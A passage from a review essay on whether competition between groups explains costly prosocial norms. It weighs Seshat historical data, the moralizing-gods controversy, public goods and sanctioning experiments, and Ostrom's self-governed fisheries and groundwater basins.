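| Agriculture | Yield per hectare, years since farming began | Predicted all three measures |
| War between societies | Range and sophistication of weapons and defences, spread of iron and cavalry | Predicted all three, iron and cavalry most strongly |
| Collective needs | Public works, irrigation, markets, money, record-keeping, population | No consistent effect |
| Conflict within societies | Social classes, cereal crops that elites could seize, levels of command | No consistent effect |
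| Religion | Belief in supernatural punishment of wrongdoing, human sacrifice | No consistent effect |

The data advance in steps of a century, which lets researchers ask what came first. Put simply, the analysis fits an equation of the form

scale in 400 BCE = a + b × scale in 500 BCE + c × cavalry in 500 BCE + …

The equation includes earlier scale because large states tend to stay large. If societies with cavalry in 500 BCE were larger a century later than their earlier size predicts, the coefficient c is positive and cavalry counts as a cause. The researchers tried all 131,072 combinations of 17 possible causes and preferred equations that fitted well with few terms.

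The link between war and state size could also run the other way, if being large helps states develop better weapons. *Rise of the war machines*, an earlier analysis of Seshat, found little sign of this. World population, contact between regions, iron-working and horse riding predicted advances in military technology, while a state's own population, territory and quality of government played no major role.

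Turchin and colleagues use the weapons as a sign of how threatened a society was, and report that they correlate at more than 0.9 with a separate measure of the intensity of war. But better weapons also make conquest easier, so they may not measure threat alone. An empire could grow because it had stronger cavalry, even if its subjects cooperated no more than before.

The 373 societies are also far from independent tests. Iron and cavalry spread across Eurasia through contact between neighbours, and horses reached the Americas only with Europeans, so part of the apparent effect of iron and cavalry may reflect differences between Eurasia and the rest of the world. The researchers reply that their broader measure of military technology covers every region and also predicts complexity.

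The test shows that societies grew after war became more intense, but it does not track which states perished or what norms they had. The claim that war weeded out badly organised states therefore comes from the theory rather than the data. Public works did not consistently predict growth, which fits that claim poorly. If competition favoured institutions that serve the whole group, societies with more roads, granaries and water systems might be expected to grow faster. Defenders of the theory could answer that such institutions arise and take effect within a single century, too quickly to show up in data recorded at hundred-year intervals.

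### Punishing gods and large societies

Researchers have long argued over one of the unsuccessful predictors in the table, belief in gods who watch people and punish wrongdoing. According to the Big Gods hypothesis, this belief helped large societies of strangers to cooperate and expand. It would ease the second-order free-rider problem, because villagers who expect a god to punish cheats need not all take on the burden of punishing them.

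In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues, several of whom helped build Seshat, reported in Nature that moralizing gods appeared too late to have driven the rise of complex societies. According to *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*, a summary from the London School of Economics, the study covered 414 societies in 30 regions and placed the arrival of belief in these gods at a "megasociety threshold" of about one million people. In 12 regions with suitable data, social complexity grew faster in the seven centuries before the first record of moralizing gods than in the seven centuries after.

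Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021) examined the study's computer code in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*. Seshat recorded the presence of moralizing gods as unknown for 490 of the 801 observations (61 per cent). The code changed all of these to known absences, which the article did not mention. Most of the unknown cases were small societies, so the recoding itself would produce a link between large populations and moralizing gods.

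The gaps in Seshat's data arose because its evidence for belief in moralizing gods came from writing, and societies without writing left no such evidence. In Hawaii, for example, moralizing gods first appear in the data when Europeans arrived and wrote about them, although reconstructions of Polynesian religion suggest that Hawaiians already believed in spirits who punished moral offences.

In three other regions, moralizing gods first appear with a conquering empire, and the coders gave each region the population of the whole empire. In the data, the Deccan in India, for example, went from a few thousand people to about 20 million in one century, just before moralizing gods appeared there. Beheim and colleagues reran the comparison with these problems in mind.

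| Regions included | Date given to the first moralizing gods | Growth of complexity afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | As recorded | Slower |
| All 12 | One century earlier | Faster |
| Six without conquest or missionaries | As recorded | No clear difference |
| Six without conquest or missionaries | One century earlier | No clear difference |
| Six without conquest or missionaries | Three centuries earlier | Faster |

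If moving a date by a century reverses a conclusion, neither the conclusion nor its reverse is secure. Beheim and colleagues say that moralizing gods came before increases in complexity once the missing data are handled properly, but their data contain few known absences. They report a correlation of 0.97 between missing values and absences in the recoded data, which implies that only about a dozen of the 311 known observations recorded an absence. A model fitted to the known cases will therefore find moralizing gods likely almost everywhere, including in small societies. The team also had a stake in the outcome, since it included Ara Norenzayan and Joseph Henrich, who had argued for the Big Gods hypothesis, and six members declared links to another database of religious history.

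Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021. They later published a corrected analysis of an expanded databank, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, and reported that the corrections did not significantly change the main findings. In *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) concluded from Seshat data that war between groups, where resources could support it, encouraged both large societies and moralizing religion, and that neither directly caused the other. This agrees with the test of 17 causes, in which supernatural punishment failed. But the same group produced both results from the same databank. Statistical methods also cannot recover the beliefs of people who left no record of them.

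The order in which moralizing gods and large states appeared matters less for cultural group selection than the dispute suggests. A belief that appears only after a state has a million subjects may still help the state survive. Conquest and missions, which Beheim and colleagues removed as a distortion, are also two of the ways norms spread under the theory, and they brought moralizing gods into the records of half the 12 regions. Neither side has tested whether the belief helped the conquerors win or merely spread along with them.

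The agreement among Turchin's studies is weaker support than their number suggests. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviewed 127 works in cliodynamics, Turchin's name for the mathematical study of history. Turchin was an author of 44, and 16 used Seshat as their data source or designed their tests around it. Seshat's compilers note that its societies tend to be larger and more politically complex than those in comparable databases. In 2026 three scholars published critical responses to Turchin's book *The Great Holocene Transformation*, and two of them, Gary Feinman and Nikolay Kradin, had co-authored the test of 17 causes.

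### Groups as the units of evolution

Timothy Waring, an economist, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist, make the broadest recent claim for competition between groups. In the preprint *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, they argue that humanity is partway through a change like the one that turned single cells into animals and plants, or solitary insects into colonies. An article in BioScience followed in 2025. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* summarises that article as claiming that culture is overtaking genes as the main force in human evolution.

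The argument begins with speed. For any trait, the rate of change is roughly

h² × S / G

where h² is how faithfully the trait passes on, S is how strongly selection favours some versions of it, and G is the time from receiving the trait to passing it on. If people have children at 20 but teach a custom one year after learning it, the custom can change twenty times as fast as a gene with the same h² and S. Waring and Wood add that culture differs more between groups than genes do, and that organised groups usually defeat individuals. As culture takes over from genes, selection should therefore shift from individuals to groups.

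They propose two measures of how far this has gone. One is the share of people's characteristics that culture determines, relative to culture and genes together. The other is the share of all variation in success that lies between groups, which is F_ST calculated on success instead of on a norm. Like the Price equation, this second measure does not show whether a group's norms made it successful, so a high value does not necessarily mean strong group selection. In the example of the two villages, the F_ST of the norm was 0.36, but 90 per cent of the variation in success lay between the villages. If nobody in either village had contributed, and the first had prospered only because of better soil, that share would have been 100 per cent.

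Other researchers had already doubted that human groups are stable enough for such a transition. Eörs Szathmáry considers them too transitory, and Stephen Stearns points out that migration mixes their genes and trade makes them depend on one another. Waring and Wood reply that cultural groups can stay distinct while their members' ancestry mixes, and the research on migrants described earlier supports this. Their reply does not address trade, which gives groups a reason to keep their rivals prosperous.

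Waring and Wood offer a conceptual model and a review of earlier research, so their case for competition between groups is no stronger than the studies they draw on. Measurement is at an early stage. According to Tech Explorist's *Culture could be reshaping human evolution right now*, they are developing models of how fast the transition is happening and plan a long-term data project.

### Large states and coercion

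Wood also warns against treating cultural evolution as moral progress, because it "can produce both brilliant solutions and brutal consequences". For example, Waring and Wood note that the health and nutrition of early farmers declined, but well-armed agricultural states still took over most of the world.

The main difficulty in using any of these datasets to explain costly prosocial norms is that they can give the same scores to societies that rely on such norms and societies that rely on force. Suppose that two kingdoms each have a million subjects, equally large territories and five ranks of officials. In one, farmers pay their taxes because their neighbours would despise a cheat. In the other, soldiers seize the grain and slaves dig the canals. Both kingdoms would score the same for scale and hierarchy, and probably for governance too.

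States usually combined prosocial norms with coercion. Rome expanded with armies of citizens who accepted long and dangerous service, and it enslaved many of the people it conquered. Its conquests may therefore be evidence that a norm of military service helped a state to grow, or that slave labour did, and a measure of Rome's size cannot separate the two effects.

These cases are still relevant to cultural group selection even though they involve coercion. In the models of punishment, penalties can hold almost any rule in place, including one that makes most people work for the benefit of a few. If forced labour feeds a larger army, competition between states could spread it by the same process that is supposed to spread fair dealing, and the mechanism-neutral version of the theory allows for this. The finding that war made states larger could therefore support cultural group selection without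 being evidence that the process favours fairness or honesty.

Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, compared 73 societies by population, levels of government and centralisation, and examined which enemies they were likely to target or kill in war. She found little or no evidence that more complex societies killed more or less indiscriminately. A sample of 73 societies could miss a modest relationship, but a strong one in either direction is unlikely.

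A direct test would need century-by-century records of whether officials took bribes or merchants cheated strangers, and of what then happened to those societies. The closest measure in the Seshat studies is belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, and whether people held that belief was unknown in three out of five cases in the data behind the 2019 paper.

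## Experiments with sanctions, migration and rivalry between groups

Historical datasets seldom record who cheated whom, but in a laboratory researchers can see every choice and control whether groups have sanctions, whether players can change groups and whether groups compete. Most experiments relevant to cultural group selection use a version of the public goods game.

### A round of the public goods game

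Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, put players in groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens worth real money. Players chose how many tokens to put into a common project and kept the rest. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each group member, including those who had put in nothing. Contributing a token therefore cost a player 0.6 tokens and gave the other three a total of 1.2 tokens.

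If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the project holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player. The contributors end with 24 and the free rider with 44. If all four had contributed everything, each would have ended with 32.

In the version with punishment, players see what the others gave and may then assign deduction points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the person punished.

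| What happens after three players contribute everything | A contributor earns | The free rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody punishes | 24 | 44 |
| All three assign the free rider 3 points | 21 | 17 |
| Two assign him 3 points, the third assigns none | 21 if he punished, 24 if he did not | 26 |

The last row shows the second-order free-rider problem, since a contributor who leaves the punishing to others earns more than the punishers. But if the same four people play again and the free rider now contributes, each earns 32 in the next round, and a punisher recovers more than twice the 3 tokens he spent. Punishment can therefore be profitable in a lasting group, so the fact that players punish is weak evidence that they are sacrificing anything for a norm.

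### Choosing between groups with and without sanctions

In a 2006 experiment, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 participants, in seven populations of 12, choose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories.

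The game lasted 30 rounds. In each round, players first chose a group and then divided 20 tokens between themselves and that group's project. The experimenters multiplied the contributions to the project by 1.6 and shared the total equally among the group's current members, so in a group of 12 a player got back about 0.13 of each token he contributed. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. Before choosing again, players saw the average contributions and earnings in both groups. In a group that spent nothing on sanctions, each player would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if no one contributed.

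| Laboratory | Chose sanctions in first round | Chose sanctions in last round | Last-round contribution, with and without sanctions | Last-round earnings, with and without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, 2006 | 37% | 93% | 19.3 and 3.2 | 51.4 and 41.9 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 16.1 and 3.0 | 48.0 and 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 18.9 and 3.4 | 50.6 and 42.0 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 14.4 and 2.2 | 42.6 and 41.3 |
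| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 18.2 and 2.1 | 49.1 and 41.3 |
| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 10.7 and 1.3 | 45.3 and 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 18.0 and 2.4 | 45.8 and 41.4 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 19.8 and 2.0 | 50.1 and 41.2 |

In five of the seven laboratories, the original result met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. In Oxford too few players had moved to the sanctioning group by the end, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more. The abstract of the 2006 paper, which Giberson (2006) reproduces, describes the sanction-free society as "fully depopulated", a slight overstatement because six of the 84 players still chose it in the last round.

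The 2006 experiment provides the clearest experimental support for the idea that a norm can spread through migration. Before the fifth round, members of the sanctioning group earned less than members of the other group, 36.7 tokens a round against 42.6. Afterwards they earned more, and players moved to the sanctioning group. Players also changed their behaviour when they moved. Most had begun in the sanction-free group, where the average contribution was about 7 tokens, yet by the end nearly all of them were contributing close to 20. If uncooperative people had kept their habits, their arrival would have lowered contributions in the sanctioning group.

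The design favoured the theory, however. Moving was free, and players could see from the two averages on the screen exactly how much better the other group was doing. A herder considering joining another people has neither advantage. Lo Iacono and colleagues add that the prices of rewards and punishments were rather arbitrary, and that nobody knows how expensive punishing could become before the sanctioning group lost its lead. Players also had no third option, such as a central authority or a right to expel cheats, which might have attracted more players than mutual punishment.

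### Where players punish the generous

Herrmann and colleagues ran their game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, including Boston, Zurich, Muscat and Chengdu. Each group of four players stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without.

In every city, some players punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in some cities, but in others players punished the generous as harshly as the free riders. Revenge is part of the reason, since players who were punished in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. Low contributors may also have resented people who made them look stingy.

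With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston, compared with 6.4 and 9.3 in the same cities without it. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Punishment increased cooperation in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

Contributions in the most and least cooperative cities differed by 6.6 tokens without punishment and by 12.3 tokens with it. Contributions fell almost everywhere without punishment, but stopped falling when it was allowed. The same game rules thus preserved cooperation in one place and its near-absence in another. This is roughly what one would expect from Boyd and Richerson's model, in which punishment can hold almost any rule in place. Competition between groups depends on differences like these, which punishment creates and then preserves.

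The experiment provides weaker evidence about why the cities differ. Herrmann and colleagues compared their results with national surveys of how far people condone tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Where people condemned these more strongly, players punished free riders more and generous players less. Antisocial punishment was also lower in countries with a stronger rule of law. The players were students of similar age and class who faced identical rules, so the payoffs in the game cannot explain the differences between cities. Players probably brought these differences with them, because in the cities where they later punished generous players most, they already contributed less in the first round, before anyone had been punished. But a habit brought from home need not be an inherited norm, since someone who grows up with unreliable courts may learn from their own experience to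 retaliate against anyone who harms them.

These results also limit what we can conclude from the migration experiment, because all seven laboratories in the replication were European and none was in a city where Herrmann and colleagues had found much antisocial punishment. Gürdal, Gürerk and Yahşi later helped fill this gap by running a similar game in Turkey. They confirmed the main findings, although players in Istanbul had ranked sixth highest of the 16 cities for antisocial punishment. An independent test in such a place would be stronger evidence, because Gürerk was one of the original experimenters.

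### Rivalry in the laboratory and between firms

Unlike these two games, a 2009 experiment by Mikael Puurtinen and Tapio Mappes had groups compete for a prize. Competition raised both contributions within groups and total earnings. It also intensified the anger and guilt that players felt over breaches of the cooperative norm. The effect on emotions is more interesting for cultural group selection, because players may have contributed more only because the prize made it profitable.

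*The origins of human prosociality* (Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, 2018) combines survey data with a game played in Paris. According to the manuscript version, players in pairs each had 10 euros and could contribute to a common pot, which grew by half before the pair split it. Players changed partners every round for 19 rounds. In the competitive version, a pair received its share of the pot only if it had contributed at least as much as a rival pair.

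Suppose everyone else gives 6 euros. Without competition, a player who also gives 6 keeps 4 and gets 9 from the pot, for a total of 13, while a player who gives nothing ends with 14.50. With competition, a player who gives 6 still ends with 13, but one who gives 5 loses his share of the pot and ends with only 5, so even a selfish player does better by matching the others. In the later rounds, players contributed about 2 euros on average without competition and about 6 with it.

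That result can be explained without a theory of norms. Francois and colleagues were more interested in whether players said afterwards that people in general can be trusted. 67 per cent said yes in the competitive version, compared with 51 per cent in the ordinary version. Gratitude for higher earnings does not seem to be the reason, because a generous rival, who reduced a player's chance of being paid, raised that player's trust as much as a generous partner did. Francois and colleagues conclude that players had learned something about how cooperative strangers are.

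They argue that the same thing happens at work, where firms compete and employees must cooperate for their firm to survive. Richerson and colleagues also count firms among the modern groups on which selection can act. The manuscript offers three pieces of evidence:

- Among 614 American workers surveyed in 2004, trust was higher in industries where the 50 largest firms had a smaller share of sales. A difference of 40 percentage points in that share went with a difference of about 8 points in the proportion of workers who trusted others.
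- American states opened their banking markets to outside banks at different times from the 1970s onwards, and new firms multiplied afterwards. About four years after a state's reform, trust there began to rise relative to other states, by an estimated 1.6 percentage points a year.
- In a German survey that questioned the same people in 2003, 2008 and 2013, employees who moved to more competitive industries became more trusting, and those who moved to less competitive ones became less so. People who stayed put hardly changed.

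The German data are the most persuasive, because they follow individuals and earlier gains in trust did not predict a move to a competitive industry. The state data are less persuasive because banking reform made credit easier to get, which could have raised trust by making people better off, whether or not firms competed harder.

None of the three measures selection. Cultural group selection would require firms with cooperative norms to outlast or outgrow other firms, or to be copied by them, and Francois and colleagues have no data on any firm's norms. Their workers may have just adjusted to a new workplace. Trust is also a belief about other people, which a person can hold without giving anything up. Francois and colleagues concede, in a passage quoted in *Does Competition Increases Trust* (2022), that permanent effects from such a short time in the laboratory "seem implausible", but suggest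 that years of exposure at work might have them.

Competition does not always have this effect. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* reviews a divided literature, in which markets sometimes reward reliability and sometimes crowd out moral concerns, depending on the institutions around them. In some experiments on rival groups, players held back because their own group's gain would be the other's loss. Francois and colleagues avoided this by letting both pairs keep their pots when they tied.

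### Repeated dealings and group competition together

In the Paris game, rivalry worked by changing the payoffs. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) asked what dispositions many generations of rivalry would produce in people, then looked for them in Papua New Guinea.

The simulated populations each had 40 groups of 24 people, who played a game in pairs. One player could give some of her endowment to her partner, who received double the amount. The partner could then give something back, which was also doubled. In some simulations, pairs within a group played 100 times. In others, each pair played once, but groups competed and richer groups could be more likely to win. A third set combined repeated play with group competition.

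Repeated play alone failed to sustain cooperation, although it is the standard explanation of cooperation between people who are not kin. It failed because of a strategy that modellers usually leave out, which Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity. For example, when each player has 5 kina (the currency of Papua New Guinea), an ambiguous reciprocator might always return 1.5 kina plus two fifths of whatever she last received. If her partner gives nothing, she returns 1.5, which looks generous. If her partner gives all 5, she returns only 3.5. When both players use this strategy, gifts settle at 2.5. Ambiguous reciprocators could invade a population of generous reciprocators, and openly stingy players then displaced the ambiguous ones.

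Competition between groups also failed to support cooperation on its own unless three conditions held together: few people could migrate, the richer group was very likely to win, and migrants moved before they played. Otherwise groups became too alike, or migrants took their gains from cooperation out of the group before the contest.

Together, the two mechanisms supported cooperation under a much wider range of conditions. Only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies lay between groups. At those values, the simple threshold above would require a costly norm to have a group effect 13 to 24 times the individual cost. The effect needed here was far smaller because repeated play had already made generous reciprocity nearly self-sustaining. As in the case of punishment, competition between groups acted as equilibrium selection, and it only had to keep generous reciprocity from drifting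 away.

The combined model predicted that people would give generously to members of their own group and return more than they received, but give outsiders little and return less than they received. Efferson and colleagues tested this with 143 adults from the Ngenika and the Perepka, two farming peoples of the Western Highlands who lived about 30 kilometres apart and remembered no hostilities with each other. Each player had 5 kina, about half a good day's wage for a labourer, and played once and anonymously, knowing only which people the partner belonged to. The players behaved as predicted. The odds of a larger opening gift were about six times as high when the partner came from the giver's own people. Players who moved second returned more than they had received when the partner came from their own people, and less when the partner was an outsider.

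The match is impressive, but it rests on one pair of peoples and could have other explanations. A Ngenika player may expect better treatment from another Ngenika because she has always received it. She may also be following a local norm about gifts that she learned from her parents and that never had to outcompete another norm. The simulations show only that such a disposition could have evolved under both pressures together, and the claim that repeated dealings alone are insufficient depends on which strategies a model allows and how they mutate. In the models by Krasnow and colleagues described earlier, individual selection was enough to sustain punishment in fairly large groups.

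### Punishing and copying for one's own benefit

If norms spread because groups enforce them, people should punish others simply for breaking them. Max Krasnow, Leda Cosmides and colleagues tested this in *What Are Punishment and Reputation For?* (2012). They told players how their partners had treated others, and let players punish those partners. Players used reputation to avoid being cheated themselves, and did not go out of their way to punish people with a bad one. When they did punish a cheat, they tended to cooperate with him afterwards, which suggests they punished to get better treatment. They spent little on reforming cheats who threatened only other people.

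That is a problem for any theory in which punishers defend the group's rules, but other experiments have had different results. In 2002 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students play a public goods game in groups that changed every round, so that no player met another twice, and 84 per cent of them punished somebody at least once. Fehr and Urs Fischbacher later paid bystanders to watch two other players, and about 60 per cent spent money to punish a player who had cheated a cooperative partner. Krasnow and his co-authors could answer that people evolved in small bands and so treat every encounter as the start of a relationship. Eric Pedersen and colleagues made a more damaging objection in 2013, arguing that earlier experiments had prompted bystanders to punish, for instance by giving them nothing else to do. In their own version, victims punished unfair players but witnesses did not,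 and the witnesses felt something closer to envy than to moral anger.

Experiments with strangers may be a poor test of whether bystanders punish, though. Among the Turkana, as described earlier, only a coward's own age-mates have the right to punish him. If enforcement normally falls to people with a recognised role, a student who watches two strangers divide money has no reason to think he should intervene. Still, the results give little support to the idea that people have a general urge to punish norm-breakers on behalf of strangers.

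Experiments on copying also raise problems for cultural group selection. Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West (2017) varied what players of a public goods game could learn about one another. This information never raised cooperation and usually lowered it. Cooperation was lowest when players could see what the most successful players had done, because they copied those players, who had contributed least, rather than the majority. Burton-Chellew and West had earlier reported that people contribute about as much when they believe they are putting tokens into a "black box" that returns money by a formula, with no other players involved, as when they know they are playing with others. If so, some of the contributions that researchers count as cooperation come from people who do not yet understand the game.

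Conformity does have some influence. Angelo Romano and Daniel Balliet (2017) told participants how a partner had behaved towards them and how other members of their group had treated that partner. Participants responded to both, but more strongly to the partner's own behaviour, and they conformed partly out of concern for their reputation. Pieter van den Berg and colleagues sorted people by whether they tended to look at which behaviour was common or which paid well, then grouped people of the same type together. The groups that looked at what was common cooperated considerably more in a social dilemma.

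So conformist learners exist and can sustain cooperation, but in mixed groups the people who copy success tend to undo it. This counts heavily against the version of cultural group selection that relies on blind copying, but much less against the normative version, as the migration experiment shows. Players in that experiment could also see who earned most, and once the sanctions had taken effect, the top earners were cooperators.

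### From an afternoon to many generations

Whether the power to punish makes players richer can depend on the length of the game. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) compared public goods games of 10 and 50 rounds. In the short game, players who could punish contributed more but spent so much on punishing that they ended up poorer than players who couldn't. In the long game they ended up richer, because they had little reason to punish once everybody contributed. The sanctioning group in the 2006 experiment needed about five rounds to overtake its rival, so a four-round experiment would have ended with the sanctioning group behind.

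In the models, whether groups stay different depends on how fast people copy one another relative to how often they migrate. Experimenters fix both when they decide how often players may move and what they see before choosing, so the experiments give no way to convert rounds into years. Players in the 2006 game could change group 29 times in one session, but fieldwork would be needed to find out how often a Samburu family could do so in a lifetime.

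The same 12 students also play from beginning to end. A norm that spreads over generations must pass to people who were not present when it began and who may not know what it is for, and the experiments leave out that step. The stakes are also much lower than in war. People might pay a token to punish a free rider but never join a raid with a 1 per cent chance of death.

Negative results in the laboratory are as hard to generalize as positive ones. Conformity had little effect among strangers who had known one another for an hour and shared no custom. A newcomer to a village meets a rule that the other villagers have followed since childhood, and may copy it for reasons that an experiment's payoffs don't capture. Herrmann and colleagues' comparison avoids part of this problem because it measures the effects of players' upbringing. It can show what students learned from two decades of life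 in Boston or Athens, but not how those lessons became common there.

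## Cases in which groups changed their norms without outside competition

A norm can also become common because a group's members decide to adopt it. They may see that a rule would benefit them, bargain over its terms and revise it when it works badly. This is the main alternative to cultural group selection as an explanation of useful norms, and it implies that a group can acquire such norms without outdoing or copying another group.

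### The fishers of Alanya

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, in *Governing the commons* (1990), collected cases of people who share a resource that each of them can deplete. One is the inshore fishery at Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, where about 100 fishers worked from small boats. In the early 1970s they raced one another to the best spots and sometimes fought over them. Members of the local cooperative, which included half the fishers, spent more than ten years trying out ways to share the spots before settling on a lasting system.

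Each September the fishers of Alanya list everyone with a licence, whether or not they belong to the cooperative. They also list the named fishing sites, which are far enough apart that a net at one does not block fish heading for the next. They draw lots for starting places. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day until May, because the fish migrate past the coast and back. According to the SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file from Arizona State University, there were 34 sites and 37 boats in 1983, so three boats sat out each day and a boat would fish every site once in 37 days.

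The system needs no paid guards. The fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there early, so anyone who sneaks in meets the person with the most to lose. The other fishers take his side because they will want the same support when their turn comes. The second-order free-rider problem hardly arises, since watching the site takes no effort beyond fishing it. Ostrom reports that the fishers easily settled the few violations at the coffeehouse.

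Kaivanto (2018) used game theory to show that lotteries for fishing sites can be fair and also raise the expected value of the whole fishery. Suppose two boats share a good site and a poor one. A boat alone earns 10 at the good site and 4 at the poor one. If both go to the same site, each earns 3 at the good one or 2 at the poor one. Once a draw sends them to different sites, neither gains by moving, and taking turns earns each an average of 7. Without a draw or other coordination, in the equilibrium where both boats use the same strategy, each chooses the good site eight times in nine. Both then end up there about four days in five, and each earns less than 4 on average.

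Alanya is weak evidence about norms that demand sacrifice, because a boat that has drawn the poor fishing site would lose by going to the good one. The rule is closer to a coordination rule than to a norm of fighting for one's people.

### The California groundwater basins

Los Angeles had a harder problem, because a company that pumped less water left more for its neighbours. California law gave landowners above an underground basin first claim to its water and let others, called appropriators, take any surplus. But after years without a surplus, appropriators who had kept pumping openly might have gained a right to what they took. Lawyers therefore told their clients to pump as much as they needed and defend their pumping later.

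In the Raymond Basin, pumping exceeded the natural supply from 1913. The city of Pasadena, which took as much as all the other users together, sued them in 1937. An expert reported to the court that users were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin that could safely supply 21,900. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land one foot deep.) Ostrom gives a simplified version of the choice they then faced, in acre-feet a year:

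| Outcome | Landowners | Appropriators |
|---|---|---|
| Before any cut | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Judge favours the appropriators | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| Judge favours the landowners | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Everyone cuts by the same proportion | 8,800 | 13,200 |

If the two judgments were equally likely, landowners could expect 8,000 acre-feet and appropriators 14,000. The proportional cut gave both sides close to those amounts without the risk or cost of a long trial. Within six months, 30 of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to share the cut, and the judge adopted it in 1944.

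Kenneth Wright, a lawyer who had worked on the Raymond case, explained the settlement's formula to water users in the neighbouring West Basin, where seawater was ruining the coastal wells. Their interim agreement bound nobody until the holders of 80 per cent of the water rights had signed, so no one risked cutting back alone. Central Basin users then modelled their own association and its rules on West Basin's, and hired the same part-time director.

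| Basin | Parties | From lawsuit to final judgment | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond | 32 | 1937–1944 | about $300,000 |
| West | about 500 | 1945–1961 | $3 million |
| Central | about 750 | 1962–1965 | $450,000 |

Complying with the pumping limits was a burden. The city of Hawthorne refused to sign West Basin's agreement and saved at least $100,000 by pumping more than its share. By 1961 the water beneath the city stood 30 to 40 feet lower than in the surrounding area, which harmed nearby users. Hawthorne gave way only after losing in court. Yet Ostrom found hardly any violations over a combined 107 years under the three agreements. An official monitor publishes every user's pumping each year, and when one water company took too much, several pages about it in the annual report were enough to make it stop.

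The users designed these rules themselves, but with help from a government. They bargained knowing that a judge would decide if they failed to agree, and the state paid part of the cost of monitoring. Ostrom doubts that the same people could have done this under a very different political system.

### Groups that failed to repair their rules

Fishers at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir did not adopt anything like Alanya's rotation. At Bodrum, about 400 kilometres west of Alanya, the government encouraged fishers to buy large trawlers and rarely enforced the rule that trawlers stay offshore. Small-boat fishers, trawler crews and charter boats competed for the same fish, and the cooperative that tried to mediate had collapsed by 1983. In the Bay of Izmir, 1,800 fishers belonged to rival cooperatives and had no rules for sharing the catch.

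San Bernardino County in California tried to imitate its neighbours. Its water agency hired a lawyer from the West and Central Basin cases and sued in 1966 to settle everyone's water rights. But it treated 15 underground basins, some of them unconnected, as one, and set up no association where users could discuss their differences. The agency suspended the case in 1974 without an agreement.

Sometimes a rule that works well for each family harms the village. At Mawelle in Sri Lanka, fishers took turns launching large nets from a beach with room for two at a time. Each net had eight shares. With 20 nets, a man with one share received 1/160 of the catch. If his two sons divided the share, each would get 1/320, but if one kept it and the other took a share in building a new net, each would get 1/168. Families therefore built more nets, each costing about three times a household's yearly income.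 By 1971 the village had 100 nets, although 20 to 30 would have been enough, and fishers launched the average net only seven times that year. A 1933 law had capped the number of nets, but some fishers persuaded officials not to enforce it.

These failures are evidence against any version of the rival account in which people reliably find the rules that serve them. *Strict access rules but no conservation*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes people as "error prone, partially informed, culturally blinkered to varying degrees", which would explain why useful rules may never appear.

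### Rules that serve those who can enforce them

In *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017) explain both good and bad rules by who can enforce them. They assume that people can tell roughly how others' behaviour affects them, and use punishment, reward or deception to get others to behave in ways that benefit them. They also assume that some people are better able to do this than others. In the models of punishment described earlier, by contrast, enforcers do not care whether a rule benefits them, and everyone gives up the same amount to punish.

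If people are about equally powerful, each wants the others not to steal, and together they enforce a ban on theft that serves everyone. If a few are much stronger, the rules should favour them. Among the Malagasy, one ethnographer counted 39 rules about authority in the household, most of which governed how a man's wife and children treated him. The Kachin of highland Burma provide a closer test, because some of their village networks had chiefs and others treated lineages as equals. Where there was a chief, villagers unrelated to him owed him an upper hind leg of every four-footed animal they killed, and injuring a person of high rank required more compensation. Neither rule applied in the egalitarian networks.

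The Kachin comparison is good evidence that power shapes the content of rules, which the punishment models do not determine. The other examples are weaker evidence because Singh and colleagues gathered them from many ethnographies without counting the counterexamples. Their comparison of Polynesian societies is also limited because the islands with the most powerful rulers had more complex societies, and warfare could have produced both the chiefs and the rules that favoured them.

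### Institutions that pay for themselves

In Powers and Lehmann's *The co-evolution of social institutions, demography, and large-scale human cooperation* (2013), people negotiate their own rules and nobody conquers anyone, so the model looks like a rival to cultural group selection. Individuals live on separate patches of land and may join an institution or stay out of it. Members can contribute to a common product or cheat. They settle by averaging their preferences what share, h, of the product to invest in something like irrigation, which lets the land feed more people. The rest pays for monitoring and penalties. Cheating does not pay as long as

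cost of contributing < (1 − h) × B × (contributors / cheats)

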